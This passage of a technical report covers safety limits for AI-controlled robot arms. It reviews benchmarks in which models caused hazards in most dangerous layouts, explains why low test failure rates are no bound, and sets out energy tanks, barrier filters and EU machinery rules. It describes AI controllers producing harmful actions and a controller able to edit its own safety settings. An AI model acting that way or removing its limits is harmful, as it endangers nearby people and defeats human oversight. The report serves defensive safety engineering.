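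| Model | Ordinary layout: task completed safely | Dangerous layout: hazard caused | Control layout: hazard caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% |
| π₀ | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% |

On average, the models caused the hazard in 83.4 percent of the dangerous layouts. They seem to have acted much as they did in the ordinary layouts, since between 83 and 90 percent of their actions were identical in both. π₀, the model that did best on the ordinary tasks, also caused the most hazards. The danger was not hard to see, since people who judged 30 of the scenes were correct about 96 percent of the time.

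Liu and colleagues repeated part of the test on real robots, with two of the models, three kinds of task and 60 trials of each model in each type of layout. The models again caused many hazards in the dangerous layouts and almost none in the controls, so the failure is not just a flaw in the simulator. A guard program lowered the hazard rate by an average of 61.7 percentage points, so the rate without it averaged at least 61.7 percent. A larger trial with three models and seven kinds of task gave a similar reduction.

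The 83 percent figure is the chance that a model goes wrong in layouts the researchers selected after checking that the usual action caused harm. It is not the chance of an accident in daily use, because the study does not estimate how often such layouts would arise by accident. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may do better.

The kinds of hazard matter more to the question of limits than the exact rate. The hazards include falling objects, hot pans, unsuitable materials in a microwave and collisions along the arm's path. Force and speed limits might soften the collisions but would do little about most of the other hazards. Liu and colleagues counted hazardous outcomes rather than injuries or forces, so their results do not show how badly a person would have been hurt.

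### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests mostly check whether a model recognises danger, without having it move a robot. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, presented the second version, which has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals
- 287 generated videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe
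- 164 images, each paired with a physical constraint on the robot

One constraint is that each arm may lift at most 10 kg, and both together at most 20 kg. The model must then point to the objects in the picture that it may lift. This test is relevant to a robot whose speed limit assumes a maximum load.

The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in about 92 percent of the written scenarios. They were worse at predicting how an action would affect the risk, getting at most 74 percent right. On the images, the models violated the constraint in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases.

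In the video test, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, and was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at 1.35 m/s, the limit calculated for a free hand in the earlier example, travels about a metre in that time.

Newer models do far better on tests of this kind. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports large gains for the planning model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) gives the scores on two tests from the company's chart. The first measures whether a model keeps to physical constraints while reasoning about a task, and the second measures whether it detects people within a metre.

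| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

*SafeAgentBench* concluded in 2024 that a better language model improved planning but hardly improved awareness of hazards. The scores in the table suggest that this is no longer true. Some recent papers still cite the older results. For example, *ARC*, a proposal for governing robots from September 2026, repeats the 2025 finding that every leading model violated at least 30 percent of constraints.

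A score of 93 percent for detecting people is far too low for a safety function. If every error were a missed person, a robot that someone approached 100 times in a shift would fail to detect them about seven times. Hansen and Xu say the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work.

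The latest test in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing robot control. According to Parada, it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *ARC* fairly objects that the test checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

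### Choosing test scenarios

These studies all count unsafe answers, plans, actions or outcomes. None reports a contact force that an engineer could compare with the 280 N limit for a brief blow to the hand. A tester can borrow their scenarios but has to add the measuring devices used in ordinary contact tests.

A tester can best start with the hazards that the limits do not cover, such as places where a hand could be trapped, objects that support something, and hot or sharp items. For each hazard, the tester can copy EnvTrap's design and build an ordinary scene, a dangerous one and a harmless control. The controls matter because a robot can score well on the dangerous scenes by refusing to do anything. ThinkSafe let through 7.6 percent of hazardous tasks, but its agents completed less than a quarter of the harmless ones.

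*RoboSafe* distinguishes three kinds of rule about the order of steps, and each suggests a scenario:

- One step has to come before another, such as taking the fork out before starting the microwave.
- A step has to follow within a certain time, such as turning off the stove.
- Two steps have to follow each other directly, with nothing in between.

Most test instructions should be ordinary, because people rarely ask a robot to hurt them. The tester should also include everyday disruptions, such as a blocked path, a dropped object or a person who returns sooner than expected.

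To test the packing arm, the tester fixes a measuring device that represents a hand where the next box should go, and tells the arm to put the box there. Suppose the arm hits the device with 190 N, backs off and tries again, 12 times in two minutes (these figures are invented). Each blow is within the 280 N limit, so the arm would pass a test of single contacts. But the repeated blows show that the AI controller treats a person's hand as an obstacle to push past, and that the safety controller doesn't stop it from trying again.

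The tester should record what the AI controller commanded as well as what the arm did. If the command exceeded a limit and the safety controller stopped the arm, the limits worked, even though the model behaved badly. If the arm caused harm while staying within every limit, a limit is missing or has the wrong value. A benchmark that reports only a refusal rate cannot distinguish these cases.

Simulation lets testers try many scenes cheaply and without endangering anyone. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) proposes that testers could also use a video model to generate footage of what would happen as the robot acts. Either method can help a tester find scenes worth building for real, but neither can replace a force measurement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which tests AI-written robot skills in simulation, lists friction, flexible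 parts, drifting calibration and nearby people as sources of failure that a clean simulator misses. It describes a passed test as evidence about the layouts tested, "not a proof of physical safety".

### Why a low failure rate is not a bound

Suppose the packing arm causes no harm in any of n different scenes, chosen at random from those it will meet at work. With 95 percent confidence, its true failure rate is then at most

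1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The failure rate could still be 4.9 percent after 60 scenes without a failure, and 1.5 percent after 200. To show that fewer than one scene in a million ends in harm, the tester would need about three million scenes without a failure.

The test scenes must differ from one another, because running the same one many times adds little. Liu and colleagues set their models to choose the most likely action every time, so a model that passes a scene once in simulation will probably pass the identical scene again. A failure rate of 5 percent can therefore mean either that every scene goes wrong one time in twenty or that one scene in twenty goes wrong every time. In the second case, a workplace that contains the bad scene has a failure rate close to 100 percent.

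The calculation also assumes that the tested scenes resemble the ones the robot will meet. This assumption can fail badly. Somebody who had tested the five models in EnvTrap on only the ordinary and control layouts would have found almost no hazards.

A small failure rate can still produce many failures. If a household robot faced one hazardous task a day and carried out 4.8 percent of them, as in RoboSafe's guarded tests, it would carry out about 17 a year. The rate is also a poor measure of severity, since the same benchmark counts a broken mug and a fork in a microwave as one failure each.

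*Towards provable probabilistic safety* argues that because nobody can check every scenario, developers should prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. Such a proof would be much better than a test score, and it would suit the standards' aim of reducing risk to an acceptable level. It would still not bound harm, because it limits only how often the robot fails, not how badly someone is hurt when it does.

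If a robot injures someone even once while staying within the limits, in a situation the engineer meant them to cover, then the limits do not prevent injuries that severe.

Test results also stop being valid when the model changes. Utomo reports that Google released Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 in April 2026 and planned to shut it down on 31 August. A firm that tested a robot with that model in the spring would have had to switch models within months and test again, whereas a limit that holds for any command would have stayed valid.

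## Adding limits on combinations and making them hold

When a check fails, repairing the limits is usually better than looking for a better-behaved AI controller, because a new version may soon replace that controller. The engineer can remove the hazard by design, keep people away from the moving robot, limit a combined quantity such as energy, or restrict what the robot does and handles. These options run roughly from strongest to weakest, since the later ones depend on more sensors, software and human care.

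European law sets a similar order. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers first to eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then to protect people against the remaining risks, and finally to tell users about any risks that the protection does not cover.

### Removing the hazard by design

Design measures need no sensor and work whatever the AI controller commands. They also reinforce each other. For the 15 kg arm that could trap a hand, the limit for sustained contact allows a speed of 0.13 m/s. Cutting the effective mass to 5 kg raises this to 0.23 m/s, and adding the soft pad from the earlier example instead raises it to 0.26 m/s. Doing both allows 0.45 m/s, more than three times the original speed for the same calculated force.

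A light arm offers less protection when it carries a heavy box, and a pad protects only where it covers the arm.

An engineer can remove a trapping gap by closing it so that nothing fits in or by widening it so that the body part fits with room to spare. ISO 13854, the standard on crushing hazards, gives minimum gaps of 25 mm for a finger, 100 mm for a hand, 300 mm for a head and 500 mm for the whole body. An arm that passes 60 mm above a bench can therefore trap a hand but should not trap a single finger. Raising the arm's lowest position by 40 mm removes the hazard for the hand too. A mechanical stop is the best way to do this, because no command can move the arm past it.

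Engineers also have to control contact area through the robot's design. Zanella and colleagues note that the literature has no controllers that actively manage contact area during an interaction. Engineers can round off edges, guard the gripper, and fit a tool changer that accepts only blunt tools.

Design can't remove every hazard, because a light arm lifts less and a box cutter has to be sharp. The remaining hazards need protection that responds to what is happening around the robot.

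### Keeping people at a distance

Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot move fast as long as it can stop before a person reaches it. The standard's method adds up everything that can shrink the gap before the robot stands still:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, T_r the robot's reaction time, T_s its braking time, v_r its speed and B its braking distance. C allows for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

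Take a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, and the reaction time of 0.15 seconds and deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared that Parma and colleagues used. An arm moving at 1 m/s then needs 1.23 m before any allowance for C and Z, and the person covers 0.88 m of that. Solving the formula for the arm's speed gives the following ceilings:

| Distance to the person (m) | Highest arm speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
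| 0.24 or less | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 2.0 | 1.59 |

If the allowances C and Z total 0.3 m, the robot's maximum permitted speed with a person 1 m away falls from 0.80 m/s to 0.52 m/s.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe several ways of measuring the distance between a robot and a person. Some systems use laser scanners on the robot to create a protective envelope that moves with it. Others use overhead cameras that trigger a warning or a stop when someone enters a zone. Others use sensors that measure the shortest distance to the person and scale the robot's speed to it. Researchers have also combined distance monitoring with power and force limiting. The robot then moves fast while people are far away, and when they come close, it slows to a permitted contact speed instead of stopping.

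Distance monitoring prevents contact only with people the sensors can detect, and only if they move no faster than the engineer assumed. An arm moving at 0.80 m/s takes 0.47 seconds to stop. Someone who runs at 3 m/s covers 1.4 m in that time, so the 1 m in the table would not be enough. Distance monitoring also doesn't help when the task requires contact, such as guiding the arm by hand.

### A speed ceiling that follows the situation

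When people have to work within reach, the engineer can replace the fixed speed limit with one that the robot recalculates as it moves. This is a combined limit, because the permitted speed depends on the robot's pose, its payload and the body part it might hit. In each control cycle, the robot would:

1. calculate its effective mass towards the nearest person from its joint angles and payload;
2. identify the nearest body part and check whether anything could trap it;
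3. look up that body part's force limit and stiffness, and calculate the permitted closing speed;
4. subtract the person's own speed towards the arm, and slow down if necessary.

For a 15 kg arm, the permitted speed ranges from 0.13 m/s near a hand that it could trap to 0.68 m/s near a back that is free to move. If a better pose lowers the effective mass to 5 kg, the range becomes 0.23 to 1.06 m/s.

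The arm has to slow down before a hand arrives. With the same reaction time and deceleration as before, slowing from 0.68 to 0.13 m/s takes 0.37 seconds. In that time the arm moves 19 cm and a hand approaching at 1.6 m/s moves 59 cm, so the robot has to recognise the hand, and the surface that could trap it, from nearly 0.8 m away.

Without this information, the robot loses most of its speed because it must assume that every contact will hit a trapped face. Zanella and colleagues explain that most factories accept this loss, partly because tracking is not yet mature and reliable enough and partly because many smaller firms prefer simple, cheap systems.

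Rustler and colleagues' program uses a similar calculation to decide whether to stop after a touch, rather than to cap the speed beforehand. At 0.4 m/s, their packing task took 6.3 seconds, compared with 21 seconds when the robot stopped at every touch. At 0.6 m/s, the robot stopped about four times per task instead of eight. The median time from detecting the contact to standing still was 0.22 seconds.

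The program updated its estimate about 25 times a second, so an arm moving at 0.6 m/s would travel 2.4 cm between updates. The method also depends on correctly identifying which part of the arm was touched, and Rustler and colleagues advise against using it where the sensors cannot guarantee that.

An error in the payload value makes the estimated force too low. Rustler and colleagues reply that industrial tasks are typically repetitive, so the payload is predictable at any moment. This is reasonable for their scripted task, but it fails when an AI controller decides what to pick up. The robot then has to weigh the load with a reliable sensor or assume the heaviest load it can lift.

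Another approach is to lower the effective mass in software. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that drives the motors so that the arm responds to a push as if it were lighter, and they report that the standard's formula then allows higher speeds. This probably does not work for a hard blow. When a 15 kg arm hits a free hand, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact, which leaves the motors very little time to change how the arm responds. An engineer should rely on the lower mass only after measuring the impact.

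### An account of the energy left to spend

An energy tank is a number in the software that tracks how much energy the controller may still use to move the arm. The engineer initially sets it to the permitted energy, and the program subtracts whatever energy the motors add to the arm's motion. When the motors brake the arm, the program adds the energy they remove back to the tank.

In the version by Benzi and colleagues, the program checks each command before it reaches the motors. If the command would overdraw the tank, the program multiplies the force by the largest factor α between 0 and 1 that satisfies

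T − αFvτ ≥ ε.

T is the energy in the tank, F is the commanded force in the direction of movement, v is the speed, and τ is the length of the control cycle. The small reserve ε prevents division by zero. Since α = 0 always satisfies the condition, the program can always find an answer. Scaling the force also preserves its direction, which matters in many industrial tasks.

The 15 kg arm from earlier starts at rest with 0.52 J in the tank, the energy at which the force on a trapped hand reaches the 280 N limit for brief contact. By the time the arm moves at 0.25 m/s, it has used 0.47 J, leaving 0.05 J. The AI controller now commands a push of 40 N. This would use 0.1 J over a 10-millisecond cycle, so the program halves the push to 20 N. The tank is then practically empty, and the arm can coast at about 0.26 m/s but cannot speed up.

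The method's main advantage is that the program does not need to know the arm's effective mass. It calculates energy by adding up force times distance, so a wrong model of the arm's inertia does not make the total wrong. Benzi and colleagues also let the limit change with the nearest body part. But they validated the design only in simulation, and a real robot would have to measure the force its motors produce. When the limit falls, the arm has to brake, because withholding energy does not slow an arm that is already moving.

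Energy from outside can also break the limit. If the robot lowers an unregistered 2 kg load by 5 cm, gravity adds almost 1 J, nearly twice the amount in the tank. Benzi and colleagues count this energy too and switch on damping if the total would exceed the limit, but this works only if the robot can measure the outside force.

Their design also adds the energy that the arm loses in a collision to the tank, so that the robot can continue at its normal speed afterwards. As a result, the tank limits the energy of the arm's motion but not the total energy that the motors can transfer to a trapped hand, so the robot still needs a separate force limit.

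### Full tanks and the meaning of passivity

Some jobs use energy continuously. A robot that polishes a table might lose 50 J to friction, so an engineer might fill the tank with 50 J so that it doesn't run out. If the AI controller instead uses all 50 J to accelerate the 15 kg arm, the arm reaches 2.6 m/s. In the standard's model, it would hit a trapped hand with a force of about 2,700 N.

Zanella and colleagues warn that the tank has no effect on the commands until it runs out of energy. A tank filled with so much energy that it never runs out is little more than a trick for proving that the robot is passive. A passive system never gives out more energy than it had stored plus what it has received. Engineers value this property because a passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive surroundings, even if nobody has modelled them.

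Passivity does not guarantee safety, though the two are often confused. It only requires stored energy to be finite, and a finite amount can still be enough to injure someone. A compressed steel spring, for example, is passive but can break a finger when released.

Refilling makes it harder to choose the tank's starting level. Zanella and colleagues describe a design that refills its tank with energy the robot would otherwise lose as heat. Its designers had to set the starting level below the safe limit by the amount of energy that the controller's virtual springs could hold. But if the tank starts with too little energy, part of the controller may switch off before the task is finished.

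Zanella and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI agent learned by trial and error to complete a task within an energy threshold. The agent might behave differently in a new situation, so its training alone does not guarantee that it will stay within the threshold. The tank can enforce the limit during training and afterwards, whatever the agent has learned. This is the right arrangement for an AI controller, but the review gives no contact forces from the experiment. Zanella and colleagues add that present methods are often too task-specific to combine easily with AI controllers.

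### Limiting power as well as energy

An energy limit does not restrict how quickly the energy arrives. Delivering 0.52 J over a second takes about half a watt, but delivering it in 10 milliseconds takes 52 W. Zanella and colleagues report that high power during contact can cause sudden, hazardous movements even when the energy stays within its limit.

In the standard's spring model, a limit on power, the rate at which the robot delivers energy, would make no difference, because the peak force depends only on the energy stored in the tissue. But real tissue may resist fast compression more strongly than slow compression, and some research on head injury relates the damage to power. A power limit also helps when the robot's energy tank has to hold more energy than a hand can safely absorb.

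Some designs therefore add a valve that restricts how fast energy can leave the tank. Suppose the arm carries 0.30 J when it touches a trapped hand, the energy of 15 kg moving at 0.2 m/s. If the robot needs 0.22 seconds to react, like Rustler and colleagues' UR10e, a valve set to 1 W lets the motors add at most 0.22 J in that time. The total is 0.52 J, just within the limit, even if the tank holds 50 J.

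The valve also slows the robot's work. Lifting a 5 kg box takes 49 N, so a 1 W valve would let the arm raise it at only 2 cm per second. The engineer could exempt the work done against gravity, but the valve would then work correctly only if the payload's mass were known.

A power limit also can't replace the force limit, as the example of the 80 W limit from 2006 showed. Limiting energy and power together is hard too. Zanella and colleagues describe a recent design that can set a strict maximum for either one, but not for both at once.

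### A filter that changes commands as little as possible

A control barrier function is a rule that alters a command as little as needed to keep the robot in a safe set of states. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then allows h to fall only at a rate proportional to its current value:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after a time t, so it never reaches zero. Among all the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter picks the one closest to what the AI controller asked for.

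To limit the arm's energy, let h be the unused part of the permitted energy:

h = E_max − ½mv².

A push F in the direction of movement uses up this margin at the rate Fv, so the rule becomes Fv ≤ γh. The motors may therefore supply less power as the margin shrinks. For the 15 kg arm, with E_max at 0.52 J and γ at 10 per second, suppose the AI controller keeps commanding a push of 30 N:

| Speed (m/s) | Energy of the arm (J) | Unused energy h (J) | Highest power (W) | Highest push (N) | What the filter does |
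|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 45 | Passes the 30 N unchanged |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 11 | Cuts the push to 11 N |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | Cuts the push to 2 N |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | −0.16 | −1.6 | −5 | Brakes with 5 N |

The last row shows what happens if someone shoves the arm beyond its limit. The filter brakes the arm to bring it back towards the safe set, whereas an empty energy tank would let it coast.

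The filter itself adds little delay. If the arm always uses the highest power allowed, it reaches 95 percent of its top speed in 0.23 seconds. Most of the delay comes from the top speed, which is only 0.26 m/s because the example assumes a trapped hand.

The rule also shows how such a filter can fail:

- **Wrong mass.** If the arm has an effective mass of 20 kg but the filter assumes 15, it still allows 0.26 m/s. The calculated force on a trapped hand is then 322 N instead of 280 N.
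- **Missing quantity.** At a standstill, the rule permits any push, because a force that moves nothing adds no kinetic energy. A trapped hand still needs a force limit.
- **Conflicting rules.** If one rule makes the arm back away from a person and another keeps it off the bench behind it, no command may satisfy both. The filter then needs a fallback, such as braking.

Parma and colleagues' filter applies the same kind of rule to distance. Benzi and colleagues criticise an earlier barrier function that implemented the standard's speed limit, because its safe set was too strict and its rules switched on and off abruptly. The mathematical guarantee covers only the safe set the engineer specified.

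### Restricting tasks and objects

These limits don't remove the hazard of a sharp box cutter or a pan of hot oil. Where such hazards are present, the engineer has to restrict what the robot may handle and which jobs it may do.

The restriction is strongest when it is physical. A locked cabinet keeps knives out of reach, and a load sensor wired to the safety controller can stop the arm when it lifts more than 5 kg. An instruction to the AI controller is much weaker. The guard programs in RoboSafe and EnvTrap reduced hazardous behaviour considerably but did not eliminate it.

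### Why the safety controller has to be separate

The proof that limits hold for any command assumes that the AI controller can issue commands but cannot change the limits. If the controller and the software that enforces the limits run on the same computer, a crash or a software update can affect both. If the controller can also edit the safety settings, it can mistakenly remove the limits that protect against its errors.

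The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A speed ceiling calculated from a fixed formula should satisfy this requirement, because the formula stays the same when the ceiling changes, but a ceiling that the AI controller adjusts from experience probably would not.

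Combined limits make it harder to keep the safety controller separate from the AI controller, because they need information that the AI controller often has and the safety controller lacks. If the AI controller reports that a box is empty when it weighs 5 kg, a safety controller that relies on this report will permit too high a speed. To stay independent, the safety controller has to measure the payload, pose and distance with its own sensors, or assume the worst-case value for anything it cannot measure.

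In Rustler and colleagues' experiment, the research program ran in ordinary robot software above the UR10e's own safety controller, which offered only preset levels of sensitivity. Even at the least sensitive setting, the controller sometimes stopped the arm before the program could. This interfered with the experiment, but it is the right arrangement, because an experimental limit can be stricter than the certified controller's limits but should never be able to override them.

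### What a performance level means

ISO 13849 rates the reliability of a safety function with a performance level from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of average probabilities, per hour, of a dangerous failure, which is one that would leave the function unable to protect anyone. The table converts the upper limit of each range into the chance of such a failure in a year of 2,000 working hours. The last column gives the default levels in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, as IBF Solutions reports them.

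| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Chance in a working year, below about | Default level for |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 | |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 | Class I robots, usually |
| c | 3 in 1 million | 1 in 170 | Emergency stop |
| d | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 | Protective stop, reduced speed, enabling device |
| e | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | |

The enabling device is a switch that a person must hold for the robot to move. The earlier edition required level d for all safety-related control functions, and a design in which no single fault disables the protection. An engineer can now depart from the default levels, but only after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

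A dangerous failure can injure someone only if a person needs the protection before the fault is found. Even so, across 1,000 robots working one shift a day, a single function that only just meets level d would fail dangerously about twice a year.

Learned models seem to fail far more often than these rates allow. Judging by its test score, Google DeepMind's best robotics model might miss 7 percent of the people nearby. If it did, and one person approached the robot each hour, the model would fail 0.07 times an hour, which is 70,000 times the ceiling for level d.

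Engineers can already buy certified versions of many of the functions in this section, including stops, speed and force limits, restrictions on the arm's position, and laser scanners that measure distance. Some arms also have certified combined limits, such as the safety-rated limits on momentum and power in Universal Robots' e-Series. A limit that depends on recognising a hand and judging whether something could trap it is much harder to certify because it needs reliable perception.

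### Safety functions that learn

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines with such systems built in. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body has to assess them, so the manufacturer cannot approve them alone.

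The category covers learning systems that perform a safety function. An AI controller that only chooses movements seems to fall outside it if a conventional safety controller enforces the limits. But if the speed limit depends on a learned model that recognises hands, that model performs a safety function. The faster option therefore puts a learned model in the part of the robot that certification had kept simple.

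The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear how far the category extends. Cristal Standards (2025) asks in a blog post whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after delivery or also models that finished training before it. Most models in use today are of the second kind. A manufacturer with such a model should probably settle the question with an assessor early.

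For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, the regulation adds three requirements:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The first requirement fits a robot in a factory cell quite well, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose robot, whose task can change with every spoken instruction.

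In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery out of the main high-risk rules of its AI Act. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the aim is to keep the requirements while sparing manufacturers two separate assessments. Until the new rules have their own standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

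In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. If that system counted as self-evolving, the new Machinery Regulation would require a record from January 2027. But the record serves only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so this rule would not give the driver a right to it. The objection is therefore partly right even where the regulation applies.

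### Matching the remedy to the failed check

The table lists the remedies for each check, with the strongest first, and the main risk that remains after them.

| Failed check | Remedies | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A force or pressure limit is too high for the chosen level of harm | Use the lower of the Fraunhofer and ISO values, and recalculate the speed | Children, frail people and untested parts of the body |
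| The measured force is too high in some poses | Lighter arm or padding; block those poses; lower the speed or tie it to the pose | Poses nobody measured; wrong payload |
| Separate limits allow a harmful combination | Reduce the maximum load or speed; add an energy tank or barrier function | Wrong mass; energy from outside; steady pushing |
| The contact area can be too small | Round off edges; guard the gripper; remove sharp objects; keep people away | Objects that someone brings in later |
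| The robot can trap a body part | Close or widen the gap; use the speed limit for a trapped body part; release pressure automatically | Furniture or a second robot that moves into range |
| Contact can repeat or continue | Prevent the contact; add a timer and a counter | Little evidence on injury from repeated or long contact |
| A small push can release a large amount of energy | Remove or secure the source; carry loads low; keep people out of the danger area | Slips, hardware failures and hazards missing from the list |
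| The AI controller causes harm within every limit | Remove the hazard; keep people away; restrict tasks and objects; add the missing limit | Situations that neither the limits nor the tests covered |
| The safety function is too slow or unreliable | Independent certified sensors and controls; lower speed; worst-case values for anything unmeasured | Rare failures, and limits that were wrong from the start |
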